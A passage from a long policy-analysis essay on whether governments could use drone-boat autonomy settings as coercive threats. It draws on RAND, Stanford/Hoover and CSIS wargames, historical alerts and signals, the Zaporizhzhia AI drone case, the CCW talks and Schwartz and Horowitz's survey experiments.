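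The signal may also have worked in one place but shifted the confrontation to another, because China next put pressure on Japan's shipping. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players did not understand the purpose of the blockade, which failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

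The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the islands. Some missiles got through the defences, and the allies suffered casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

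### What drove the escalation

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. The United States could not tell what the AI-directed blockade meant. China may have thought it could apply pressure at low risk by attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft, since nobody would die. People then chose to sink the submarine. Slower weapons might not have prevented either the misunderstandings or that decision.

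The two sides also automated different things. Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines into danger, while China left many decisions to AI but still had people aboard its vessels. RAND judged the allied arrangement less likely to cause escalation, because people have time to step in and losing a machine gives less reason to retaliate. But the arrangement also left the allies reacting to China, which largely decided when the crisis would escalate.

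That is the closest the game came to showing that autonomy brings leverage. However, China gained its advantage by confusing its opponents with moves they could not interpret and then driving their fleets away with missiles, an ordinary use of military force. It did not create a shared danger and wait for them to yield.

The first human deaths changed how people played. Wong recalled that they "really raised the temperature" and that "it was a different game after that". Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. An opponent can destroy a machine without killing anyone, so it has less reason to expect a violent response.

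This is a problem for the government with the drone boats, because its rival can sink an empty boat at little risk, whereas a boat that wrongly fires at a crewed frigate may kill sailors with its first shot. The simple model of an exchange of fire counted every shot equally, but the chance that a shot leads to war probably depends heavily on whether it kills anyone. Losses of machines can also lead both sides to escalate. In the RAND game, each attack on an uncrewed target must have looked like a small step, and together they led to the sinking of a crewed submarine.

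Another RAND finding, more favourable to uncrewed forces, is that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. This goes against Leys's worry about replacing American troops in Korea with machines. Both RAND findings could be right if allies care mostly that the forces are there, while opponents care about what would follow an attack on those forces.

A signal meant for people may reach a machine first. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. Sacks, citing recent wargames, adds that designers often program autonomous systems to act quickly on any opportunity, so the systems may escalate where a person would hold back. If the second state's ships relied on such software, it might respond to a change in the boats' mode by firing first.

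RAND calls its report exploratory, and all these findings come from a single game. Different players might have had China ignore the submarine or protest about the missile defences. Games are better at showing how and why people make a decision than how often they would make the same one. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, games can reveal, for example, which intelligence players discount and whether working in a team makes them more aggressive. RAND's game shows that players can think of using an autonomy setting as a signal, but it doesn't show that governments usually would.

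### Fire orders near Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment in which 48 teams faced the same decision. The 214 participants, who had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds, played senior American officials advising the president in a crisis set in 2026. Vessels of China's maritime militia, crewed by fishermen, were manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group near Taiwan and had fired on a helicopter without hitting anyone.

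The Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), the briefing given to players, described overworked crews and defences that were too slow for the growing number of threats. A new AI system could link the defences of every ship in the group. It could leave the final decision to fire to a person or work fully autonomously, and full autonomy made it 25–30% more effective in combat. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis.

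Each team could recommend any number of orders from a list of seven. Three orders concerned the autonomy setting, and four concerned the rules of engagement.

| Autonomy setting | Rules of engagement |
|---|---|
| The AI picks the target and fires | Fire at Chinese vessels close to the group |
| The AI picks the target and a person decides whether to fire | Hold fire unless fired upon |
| A person does both | Hold fire without the president's approval |
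| | Hold fire at all costs |

A team could therefore combine automatic fire with an order to shoot only in reply, or full human control with permission to shoot at any vessel that came close. These options are closer than those in most wargames to the choices a real commander would face. But the briefing gave teams a good defensive reason to choose automatic fire and told them to avoid escalation, so a team that chose it was not necessarily practising brinkmanship.

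Lamparth and colleagues did not report what share of the human teams chose each order, so their experiment can't show how popular automatic fire was. They mainly wanted to compare people with language models, and found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than people to use the weapon only for targeting. The experiment does show whether the teams' choices depended on how reliable the weapon was.

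### Accuracy made no clear difference

The experimenters randomly varied two facts about the AI system. Some teams learned that it had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in tests, and others that the figure was 95–99%. Some learned that the crew was well trained and that the system had gone through trials in stressful conditions, while others learned that only part of the crew had hands-on training. Neither difference significantly affected the human teams' choices.

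At first sight, this suggests that the shared risk would be hard to control precisely. The less accurate system made between 3 and 30 times as many errors as the more accurate one, a gap at least as wide as the whole workable range in the strait example. A government would give the less accurate system less autonomy whether it was trying to stay within such a range or only to avoid accidents. If the teams were doing neither, they may have chosen a setting for other reasons and accepted whatever risk came with it.

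The teams may have had a good reason, though, because even the better system was far too inaccurate for automatic fire in a crowded sea. In the strait example, a workable setting needed at most one wrongful shot in about 2,300 encounters, whereas the better system misjudged at least one threat in 100. Some of those misjudgements might be missed attackers rather than wrongful shots, but a careful team could still have refused automatic fire with either system, so the difference in accuracy would not have affected its choice. Teams might have chosen differently with a weapon that misjudged one threat in 10,000.

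The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Suppose that 24 teams heard about each level of accuracy, and that 40% of teams would choose automatic fire with the less accurate weapon and 60% with the more accurate one. A standard significance test would detect that difference only about 28% of the time. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the shares were about as far apart as 30% and 70%.

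In an earlier version of the paper, with data from 107 players in 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues reported a tendency towards an effect of accuracy but called the result statistically limited. In the later version, with about twice as many players, they reported no effect. This makes a very large effect unlikely, but officials might still respond somewhat to a weapon's accuracy.

The same teams did respond to China's behaviour, which the experimenters varied in the second half of the game. Their own attitudes seem to have mattered too. Teams that chose aggressive actions in the first half chose them again in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that began with de-escalatory actions. However, the scoring was crude because it counted full human control of the weapon as being as aggressive as automatic fire, so a team could hand every decision to the AI without changing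 its score.

### A misfire that no team could prevent

In the second move, the president switched on the AI system regardless of what the team had recommended. Three days and hundreds of incidents later, an American destroyer in the network opened fire on militia vessels and caused heavy casualties. People in China treated the dead fishermen as heroes and called for revenge, while America's allies stayed silent.

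The script's timing was plausible. In 300 incidents, a system that was 95–99% accurate would misjudge 3 to 15, and one that was 70–85% accurate would misjudge 45 to 90. But the misfire happened in every game, so teams that had asked for full human control faced the same disaster as teams that had asked for automatic fire.

The experimenters then randomly assigned each team one of two versions of China's behaviour. In one, China claimed the seas around Taiwan as internal waters and moved to take control of flights to the island. In the other, China condemned the attack, announced military exercises and called for calm, and the militia and coast guard vessels withdrew from around the carrier group. A government practising brinkmanship would want that kind of withdrawal, but this one was scripted rather than chosen by a team that felt threatened.

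Teams responded by choosing from a new list that included diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations and military action, but not the fire orders. A team could mention the weapon in its written plan, but it was not asked whether to tighten the setting after the misfire or keep it loose to maintain the pressure. Each team therefore made only one formal choice about autonomy, before seeing how China would respond, whereas a graded threat requires a series of choices.

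### Newer games

Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, described playing a later run of the Hoover game in autumn 2025 with political staffers and China specialists in Washington. The players acted as vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission and advised Xi Jinping on whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been in combat.

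Keating's group switched the system on but required a human order before it fired. It malfunctioned anyway and killed American personnel. Every group made the same choice and, according to Keating, kept to it however dangerous the crisis became.

This is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that officials would loosen autonomy step by step, because the players faced a rising crisis and could have chosen a looser setting but did not. The evidence is still weak, because Keating does not say how many groups played, and Americans playing Chinese leaders may be more cautious than the leaders themselves. Any group would also have had an obvious reason not to give the system more freedom after a malfunction had killed people. And the players had seen the system fire without the order it was supposed to need, so they had little reason to believe that the setting controlled the risk.

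CNAS (2024) published the results of a tabletop exercise, run with Hoover's wargaming director, about a future crisis in the South China Sea. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reported that both sides had large fleets of uncrewed vessels and aircraft, and that the experts considered safety rules for them. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused to. Their task was to reduce the risk of accidents, so their advice doesn't show that they would have rejected brinkmanship. But a government that had publicly promised to keep its uncrewed vessels predictable would find it harder to threaten a rival with their unpredictability.

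In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) compared remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Their game was about how well the vehicles fought in small ground battles, and it did not include a political crisis in which players could use autonomy as a threat.

### A game that would separate the motives

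Neither RAND nor the Stanford researchers measured how much changing a setting altered the chance of war. They also did not separate the two reasons a team might loosen a setting, which are to fight better and to frighten the opponent. New games could separate these reasons by varying what the looser mode does. It would make the boats more effective in combat in only some of the games and, independently of that, add a known risk of accidents in only half of them.

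Teams that only wanted to defend their ships would give the AI more autonomy when that improved combat performance, and avoid doing so when it made accidents more likely. Teams practising brinkmanship would be more willing to give it more autonomy when that made accidents more likely, at least while the risk stayed tolerable. The clearest sign of brinkmanship would be a team choosing a mode whose only effect was to make accidents more likely.

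The opponent would have to be another team of people, free to withdraw, hold its position or loosen its own settings. Play would last at least six rounds, so that each side could tighten or loosen its settings in response to the other. Umpires would use a random draw, with odds that depended on the settings, to decide whether a boat fired wrongly. Such an error would not automatically end the game. Before each round, every player would privately estimate the chance of war and explain the team's choice. Researchers could check whether loosening a setting had changed the opponent's estimate. They could also randomly vary what each team knew about the other's system, as CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* did in its crisis games.

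Some teams should also have an older way to create the same danger, such as ordering crewed ships to sail recklessly close to the opponent's. If they used this option as often as other teams loosened the boats' autonomy settings, autonomy would have no special appeal as a threat. If they used it more often, the risk of deaths among their own crews might be part of what made the threat convincing.

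Such a game would need many players. About 48 games would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 30% to 70% in the share of teams that loosened the setting. With two teams of four or five people in each game, that is roughly 430 people, twice as many as in the Stanford experiment. Detecting a shift from 40% to 60% would take about 194 games and more than 1,700 people. Fewer people would be needed if each played through several crises, but a team that had seen a misfire in one crisis might be more cautious in the next.

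## Could an adversary see the setting?

Players in a wargame know what a rival has done because an umpire tells them. In the strait, the second government would have to find out for itself that the drone boats had gone from "ask before firing" to "fire unless stopped". There are four separate things it might try to learn:

- capability: whether a boat can choose a target and fire without a person
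- setting: whether the mode that allows this is switched on now
- risk: how likely that mode is to start a war
- purpose: why the first government chose it

Some autonomous weapons have only one setting. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations counts an anti-personnel mine as autonomous in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), because it explodes when someone steps on it. Anyone who knows where a mine is also knows what it will do. A drone boat has the same hull, gun and sensors in every mode, so an adversary cannot tell the mode from the hardware. An officer can also change the mode in seconds, and change it back before a spy's report reaches anyone.

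This makes the setting the hardest of the four to observe. The government that owns the boats knows the setting exactly, but its opponent can hardly see it. The opponent can learn about capability from hardware and exercises, and can guess at the purpose from the demands that accompany a change. The risk is uncertain to both sides, since even the owner would need tens of thousands of trials to estimate it.

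### How much evidence the opponent needs

The second government doesn't have to be sure. Suppose the risk of war is 1% with the boats in the tighter mode and 8% in the looser one, and that it yields if it thinks the risk is above 4%, as before. If b is the probability it gives to the looser mode, its estimate of the risk is

b × 8% + (1 − b) × 1%, which is above 4% when b is above 3/7, or about 43%.

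Suppose the adversary initially puts the chance that the looser mode is on at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. To reach 43%, or odds of 3 to 4, it needs evidence that is three times as likely to appear in the looser mode as in the tighter one. Several weaker clues can add up to this. If each day's evidence were 1.5 times as likely in the looser mode, three days' evidence would be about 3.4 times as likely, provided the clues were independent and the setting stayed the same. A mode that lasts a week is therefore easier to detect than one that changes every few hours.

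An adversary could get evidence of the setting through seven channels. All of them have a military drawback, because whatever makes the setting clear to an adversary usually also helps the adversary fight the boats.

| Channel | What it can show | How to fake it | What clarity costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | Setting and purpose, if true | Announce a change and leave the boats alone | The opponent knows which rules to plan around |
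| Behaviour in encounters | How boats react to a given approach | Delay automatic fire, or have an officer approve shots instantly | The opponent learns the firing criteria and can build decoys |
| Radio traffic | Whether boats are in contact with officers | Send dummy messages, or use a hidden link | Signals reveal positions, while silence gives up control |
| Intercepted orders | Setting, sometimes purpose | Send false orders in a code the opponent can read | The opponent can read the real orders too, and perhaps forge some |
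| Spying | Any of the four | Feed false documents to a known agent | Access to the boats' network could let the opponent disable them |
| Wreckage | Capability, perhaps the last stored setting | Load misleading software | The opponent gets the design and the target data |
| Inspection or logs | Software and setting at the time of the check | Change the mode afterwards, or hide an override | Inspectors may find weaknesses in the software |

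### Turkey's announced rules of 2012

An announcement is the easiest channel to use, and its value depends on how often a bluffer would make the same one. If a government that had left its boats in the tighter mode would announce a change one-third as often as a government that had loosened them, the announcement supplies exactly the factor of three needed. If the bluffer would announce a change half as often, the second government's estimate of the risk rises only to about 3.3%, and that government stays where it is.

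Turkey publicly changed its rules of engagement in a real crisis. On 22 June 2012, Syrian air defences shot down a Turkish reconnaissance jet and killed its two crew. Four days later, Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told parliament that the rules had changed and that Turkish forces would treat as a target any military element that approached from Syria and posed a security risk. Within days, Turkey sent up F-16s when Syrian helicopters flew near the border, and told the press about it. But Turkish jets did not shoot down a Syrian aircraft until September 2013, when they destroyed a helicopter, and they shot down a Syrian fighter in March 2014.

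For almost 15 months, then, Syria had only a speech and some patrols as evidence that the rule was in force. The shootdowns were much better evidence, but Syria got it only by losing aircraft.

Russia had seen both the speech and the shootdowns by the time its jets began flying over Syria in 2015. When some of them entered Turkish airspace that October, Turkey said its rules applied to every country's aircraft but did not fire. On 24 November, a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber. Turkey said the bomber had crossed its territory for 17 seconds after repeated warnings. Russia denied both the crossing and the warnings.

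Russian commanders almost certainly knew about the rule, which had been public for more than three years. They may well have believed that Turkey would not enforce it against a nuclear power, and Turkey's restraint in October gave them some reason to think so. In that case they saw the setting correctly but misjudged the risk. The first government in the strait could cause the same error if its boats held fire through several close approaches after a loud announcement, even if they did so only because the software had classified each ship as harmless.

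People made the decision to fire in all these incidents, so the case is evidence about rules of engagement, not autonomy. An opponent can check a rule about borders against what it sees at the border, but it has no comparable way to check whether an officer was able to cancel a shot.

### The nuclear alerts of 1962 and 1969

Governments have also signalled by changing how ready their forces are, which is closer to a change of mode. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American bomber and missile force went to DEFCON 2, one step below the level for imminent nuclear war. Its commander, General Thomas Power, spoke to his units about the alert by radio in plain English, so Soviet listeners could understand him without breaking a code. They could also compare his message with physical evidence, because dozens of B-52 bombers were in the air at any time and the smaller B-47s had scattered to other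 airfields, some of them civilian.

Soviet intelligence could therefore learn the level of readiness, but the purpose was harder to infer. Power seems to have chosen to broadcast in plain English without asking Washington, so a Soviet analyst who took the broadcast for a message from Kennedy would have been mistaken.

In October 1969, President Nixon ordered a nuclear alert, kept secret from the American public, as part of his attempt to look dangerous over Vietnam. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri reconstructed it from declassified records in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003). The orders called for steps that the Soviet Union would notice but that would not look threatening in themselves. Bomber units cancelled training flights so that more aircraft could stand ready, some commands stopped using their radios, and late in the month nuclear-armed B-52s flew over the Arctic. Most of the officers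 who carried out the orders did not know their purpose.

The alert's purpose was not obvious to Moscow either. The Soviet Union had fought China on their border that year, so it could have connected an American alert with China as easily as with Vietnam. Some historians have since suggested that Nixon did have China partly in mind. Since people who can read the American files still disagree about the purpose, a Soviet analyst with a few radio intercepts had little chance of being certain of it.

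Both alerts were easier to observe than a change in the drone boats' software mode, which involves no physical movement. Putting bombers on alert moves aircraft, fuel and crews, and an opponent with radar and radio receivers can count them. The first government could add physical signs, for example by sending the command ship out of radio range of its boats, which would make it harder for an officer to stop a shot. That would be fairly convincing, but the government would give up the fine control that made an autonomy setting attractive.

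### Watching the boats and listening to them

Ordinary encounters reveal very little, because a boat that works properly holds its fire in either mode when a harmless ship goes by. If the second government watched 200 encounters a day for five days, then at the hypothetical error rates given earlier, it would have a 99% chance of seeing no wrongful shots if officers approved each attack, and a 90% chance if the boats fired unless stopped. Five quiet days are thus only very weak evidence for the tighter mode. A wrongful shot would be about ten times as likely in the looser mode, so seeing one would be more than enough to change the second government's mind, but that shot may already have killed some of its sailors.

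The adversary could instead probe with an uncrewed decoy that behaved like an attacker. The decoy would draw fire, and the delay before the shot might show whether a person had approved it. But "fire unless stopped" includes a few seconds for the officer to cancel, and a quick officer can approve a shot in the same time. Jamming the link as well would be a better test, since a boat that needs approval could not get it. But a boat set to "fire unless stopped" would then follow whatever default its programmers had written for a lost link, so the test might reveal that default rather than the setting. The test would also be a hostile act during a crisis.

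Radio traffic is a similarly weak sign of the setting. In either mode a boat sends its officer a picture of the target, and the only difference is whether it needs a reply before it fires. An eavesdropper who could count the messages but not read them could tell the modes apart only by noticing a missing reply, and only when a boat had picked out a target. Complete silence could mean that nobody was supervising, that the boats were hiding, or that they had orders to do nothing.

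A graded threat makes the setting harder for an adversary to see, because each step has to be told apart from the one before it, and neighbouring settings produce more similar evidence than the two extremes do. Sacks's tripwire is easier to see, since its owner can demonstrate a single permanent rule in peacetime.

### The wreckage at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times reported on 24 August that artificial intelligence had chosen the drone's target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays the account Ukrainian officials and drone specialists gave the newspaper. They said operators had sent the drone towards a particular station, and on the last stretch it picked a target by itself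 using software trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. The module was not encrypted, so they could examine its stored terrain images and code showing which kinds of object the software had learned to attack.

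Radio silence is weak evidence of autonomy, because both armies also steer drones through fibre-optic cables, which emit no radio signal. A minicomputer with terrain images might be used only for navigation. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but that doesn't show what they were used for. The target-recognition code is the strongest clue, and together with the missing antenna it is good evidence that no person chose the final target.

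The case still has gaps. The reporters saw the remains of two other drones from the attack, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Most of the analysis comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. The code cannot confirm what the software recognised on 6 July, because it shows only what the software was able to recognise. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that when a drone has flown under jamming, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike.

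Investigators could infer that the Molniya was operating autonomously because it was built without an antenna, so no operator could reach it in flight. A mine's design likewise shows that it works without an operator. A drone boat that can switch between modes needs an antenna, so its wreckage would look the same whether or not an officer had approved the last shot. A log on board might reveal the mode if the owner had failed to encrypt it.

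The report also appeared seven weeks after the strike. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, so it already knew roughly what the drones could do. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing them around the city since May. A delay of weeks is short enough for learning about a new weapon, but a crisis over a strait might end in ten days.

### Inspection, logs and the Geneva talks

A government that wanted its opponent to see the setting could invite inspectors to read the boats' software in harbour. The inspectors would still need to know that the boats at sea were running the same software in the same mode an hour later.

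To address this problem, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that states record each attack, including what the operator saw and what command they gave. The state would keep the record and give a treaty organisation only a "hash", a short string of characters computed from the file. The hash would not reveal the file's contents, but it would no longer match the file if anyone altered it. In a later dispute, the state would produce the record and the organisation would check it against the hash.

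The method works well for showing that a person approved a shot, but brinkmanship requires proof that nobody could have stopped it, and logs are much worse at providing that. A record with no approval in it is consistent with a boat that nobody could stop, but also with an officer who was watching and could have cancelled the shot using a control that the log did not cover. It is easier for a government to prove that it has a control, by using it, than to prove that it has no hidden one. The hash is also useful only once someone opens the file, and a government under threat has to decide before then.

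Michael Horowitz suggests a more modest arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. An Autonomous Incidents Agreement would give governments a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. It would be modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to manage dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Horowitz thinks it could build on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents. Rivals could use the forum to explain which modes their boats have and what the boats do when they lose contact. They might also agree on a light or radio beacon to signal the current mode.

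A beacon would be as easy to fake as an announcement, although a navy that lied with it would find it useless in later encounters. The agreement would also work against brinkmanship because it aims to make accidents less likely to escalate. If it succeeded, the shared risk could fall too low to make the target yield, even if the target saw the setting clearly.

Governments have no agreement that would let them check each other's settings. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers these weapons, works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports in *Russia and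 the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and objected to a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions".

A stronger mandate might not have produced inspections either. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the convention's group of governmental experts, would have states limit an autonomous weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks, which are nearly the settings a commander of drone boats could loosen. But it left each state to check its own compliance through legal reviews and internal investigations, and it made sharing practices with other states voluntary. The draft also defined these weapons by what they "can" do without an operator. A boat with several modes would meet that definition even if a human approved every shot, so a complete count of such weapons would not show which mode any of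 them was in.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the report a good start on human control but says it leaves a gap for weapons operating where nobody can observe them. Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a state could give its weapons more autonomy in a crisis without breaking any commitment, and so would have nothing to declare.

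Governments could take some smaller steps without a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a working paper Brazil submitted that year on using a technical standard for robotics as a building block for confidence-building measures. Common terms would help a government understand a rival's announcement, but not decide whether to believe it.

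### Players who did not know what they faced

If the second government can't see the setting, it may still take it into account. The 2023 games by CSIS offer some evidence on how officials act when they know little about a rival's AI. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a nuclear-armed "Green State" whose ally was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed "Purple State". The organisers scripted Purple to escalate in every round. They randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group was told how far Purple had built AI into its forces and government.

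In the opening crisis, the two groups chose responses of about the same overall severity, but their styles differed a little. The players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of signal 10 times, against 4 in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to pick up faint signals. Those who didn't know more often chose mid-level moves (60% of their choices, against 36%) to test what Purple could do. They also put more effort into diplomacy and wanted both sides to understand each other's AI better.

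The groups responded differently once Purple had launched widespread conventional strikes. Players who knew about Purple's AI answered with limited attacks and tried to leave a way out of the conflict. Those who did not know hit harder, though without nuclear weapons, and argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". This was the only statistically significant difference among six main comparisons. Even if knowing about the AI made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time, so the finding needs to be replicated.

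The games also varied what players knew about AI across a rival's whole military and government, which is much broader than a weapon's setting, and nobody told players that Purple had just loosened a rule to frighten them. Still, the result suggests a danger for the first government, because an opponent that can't tell which mode the boats are in might sink them to be safe. When Purple's AI was unknown, players leaned towards attacking its weapons directly, although the two groups' choices of target did not differ significantly.

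Some players raised the related worry that attacks on communications could leave a rival's software working from old information and giving worse advice. That is a reason for the second government not to jam the boats just to see what they do.

### A trial with hidden settings

Two friendly navies could measure how visible a setting is. One would operate the drone boats with simulated weapons, tossing a coin each morning to choose between "ask before firing" and "fire unless stopped" for the day. The other would watch with ships, aircraft and radio receivers, and report each evening which mode it thought was on. If the observers were right three days out of four in each mode, their reports would provide the factor of three that the second government needs. A trial of about 30 days would have an 80% chance of distinguishing that level of skill from guesswork.

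The operators should behave as a government practising brinkmanship would, trying every day to convince the other side that they were in the looser mode, whether or not they were. The organisers would add the channels one at a time, starting with encounters and radio traffic, then announcements, then logs or a visit from inspectors, to find out which ones still show the true setting despite the deception. They would then repeat the trial with settings that are closer together and change several times a day.

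The graded threat would pass if observers could follow each step within a day or so without the operators having to reveal anything that made the boats easy to defeat. If observers could identify only a setting that stayed on for weeks, a tripwire would be a better use of the boats. If they identified the setting no better than chance until the operators announced it, the threat would depend on whether the opponent believed the announcement.

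Archives could help with the historical cases. Soviet intelligence reports from October 1969 would show whether analysts noticed the American alert, how long it took them to notice, and whether any of them connected it with Vietnam.

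## Would the adversary give way?

Even if the second government learns for certain that the drone boats now fire unless an officer stops them, it may keep its warships in the strait, because officials may not weigh the risk from a machine the way the formulas assume. The most direct evidence comes from Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), a set of experiments on how British legislators and members of the public respond to an automated nuclear threat.

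### A threat over Estonia

The scenario takes place in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. The warning came in three versions:

- ambiguous: Putin adds only that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack
- explicit: Russia will respond by launching at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries, on Putin's decision
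- automated: Russia makes the same nuclear threat, but its AI systems will launch by themselves if they detect the attack

Both nuclear versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, so nobody had to guess whether the automatic system was on.

Schwartz and Horowitz registered their hypotheses in advance. They surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Each member of the public read the ambiguous version and one of the nuclear versions, while the MPs read all three. In the first survey, respondents read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left this out of the later two surveys because a real system might have an override.

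The table shows how the automated threat differed in its effects from the one Putin controlled.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher (p < 0.001) | Over 13 points higher, significant | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower (p < 0.05) | Lower, not significant | 9 points lower (p ≈ 0.02) |
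| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher, significant | Higher, significant | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The public believed the threat more when it was automated, but was significantly more willing to back down only in the first survey. In that survey, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when he controlled it. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it.

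The MPs showed the opposite pattern. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% under either threat, but fewer of them would cross the line when a computer was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for the automated system, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, MPs may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if they could cite an unprecedented machine threat. The experiment did not test either explanation.

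Nine percentage points is only about ten of the 117 MPs. On the full seven-point scale of support, the difference was 0.18 points. In their 2025 preprint, Schwartz and Horowitz reported a p-value of about 0.04 for this difference, using a test that looked only for an effect in the predicted direction. A test for an effect in either direction would give about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

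The two ways of scoring also give different results for what moved the MPs. On the seven-point scale, making the nuclear threat explicit had about twice the effect of automating it. But when the answers were reduced to support or no support, support fell 13 points between the ambiguous and automated threats, and automation accounted for 9 of them. If the scale is the better measure, a government could get more leverage by making its threat explicit than by automating it.

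Voters' views can affect those who decide whether to fight. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees. Favourable public opinion made participants more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear country. It also made other states' nuclear threats seem more credible to them.

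### Fear of accidents, and the backlash

The public expected automation to cause accidents, but the MPs did not. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that legislators may trust the tests a state would run before switching on an automated system. They also suggest that fear of an accident could help the coercer, because a frightened target might back down.

Whether the adversary would give way depends on whether backing down removes the danger. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived danger of attacking by about 12 points and the perceived danger of an accident if NATO stayed out of Estonia by about 13. A threat's leverage comes from the difference between these two risks, which automation did not increase on average. Respondents still became less willing to attack, so they may have been reacting to the overall level of danger. A government that relied on this reaction could lose its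 leverage once the opponent's advisers pointed out that yielding would leave the automatic system switched on.

The threats also provoked a backlash. Schwartz and Horowitz found that members of the public who received an explicit threat saw Russia as more dangerous than those who received the ambiguous warning. They were also more willing to raise military spending "significantly" and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly increase the backlash, perhaps because opinion was already close to its limit. The MPs were not asked these questions. A target takes years to turn higher spending into stronger forces, so a leader who cares mainly about winning the present crisis may ignore the backlash.

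### From Estonia to the strait

The experiments tested something closer to a tripwire than to a graded threat. Russia's system had one fixed rule, and respondents compared a human decision with an automatic one, with no settings in between. Schwartz and Horowitz propose studying different degrees of automation. Russia's threat was also meant to deter a NATO attack, whereas the drone boats are supposed to make ships leave, which is usually harder.

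The result is even less certain to carry over because it concerns nuclear weapons. As Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in August 2026, conventionally armed drones are far less destructive, so automating them is much less risky. That could make automation in the strait less frightening, or more believable because a government might really do it. The survey respondents were also in no danger. An MP answering a survey alone doesn't face frightened constituents, calls from allies or cabinet colleagues who need persuading.

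### Do nuclear threats make states yield?

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether nuclear danger makes governments give way. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour, and found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than others. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, which Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Roundtable XI-15*, nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%.

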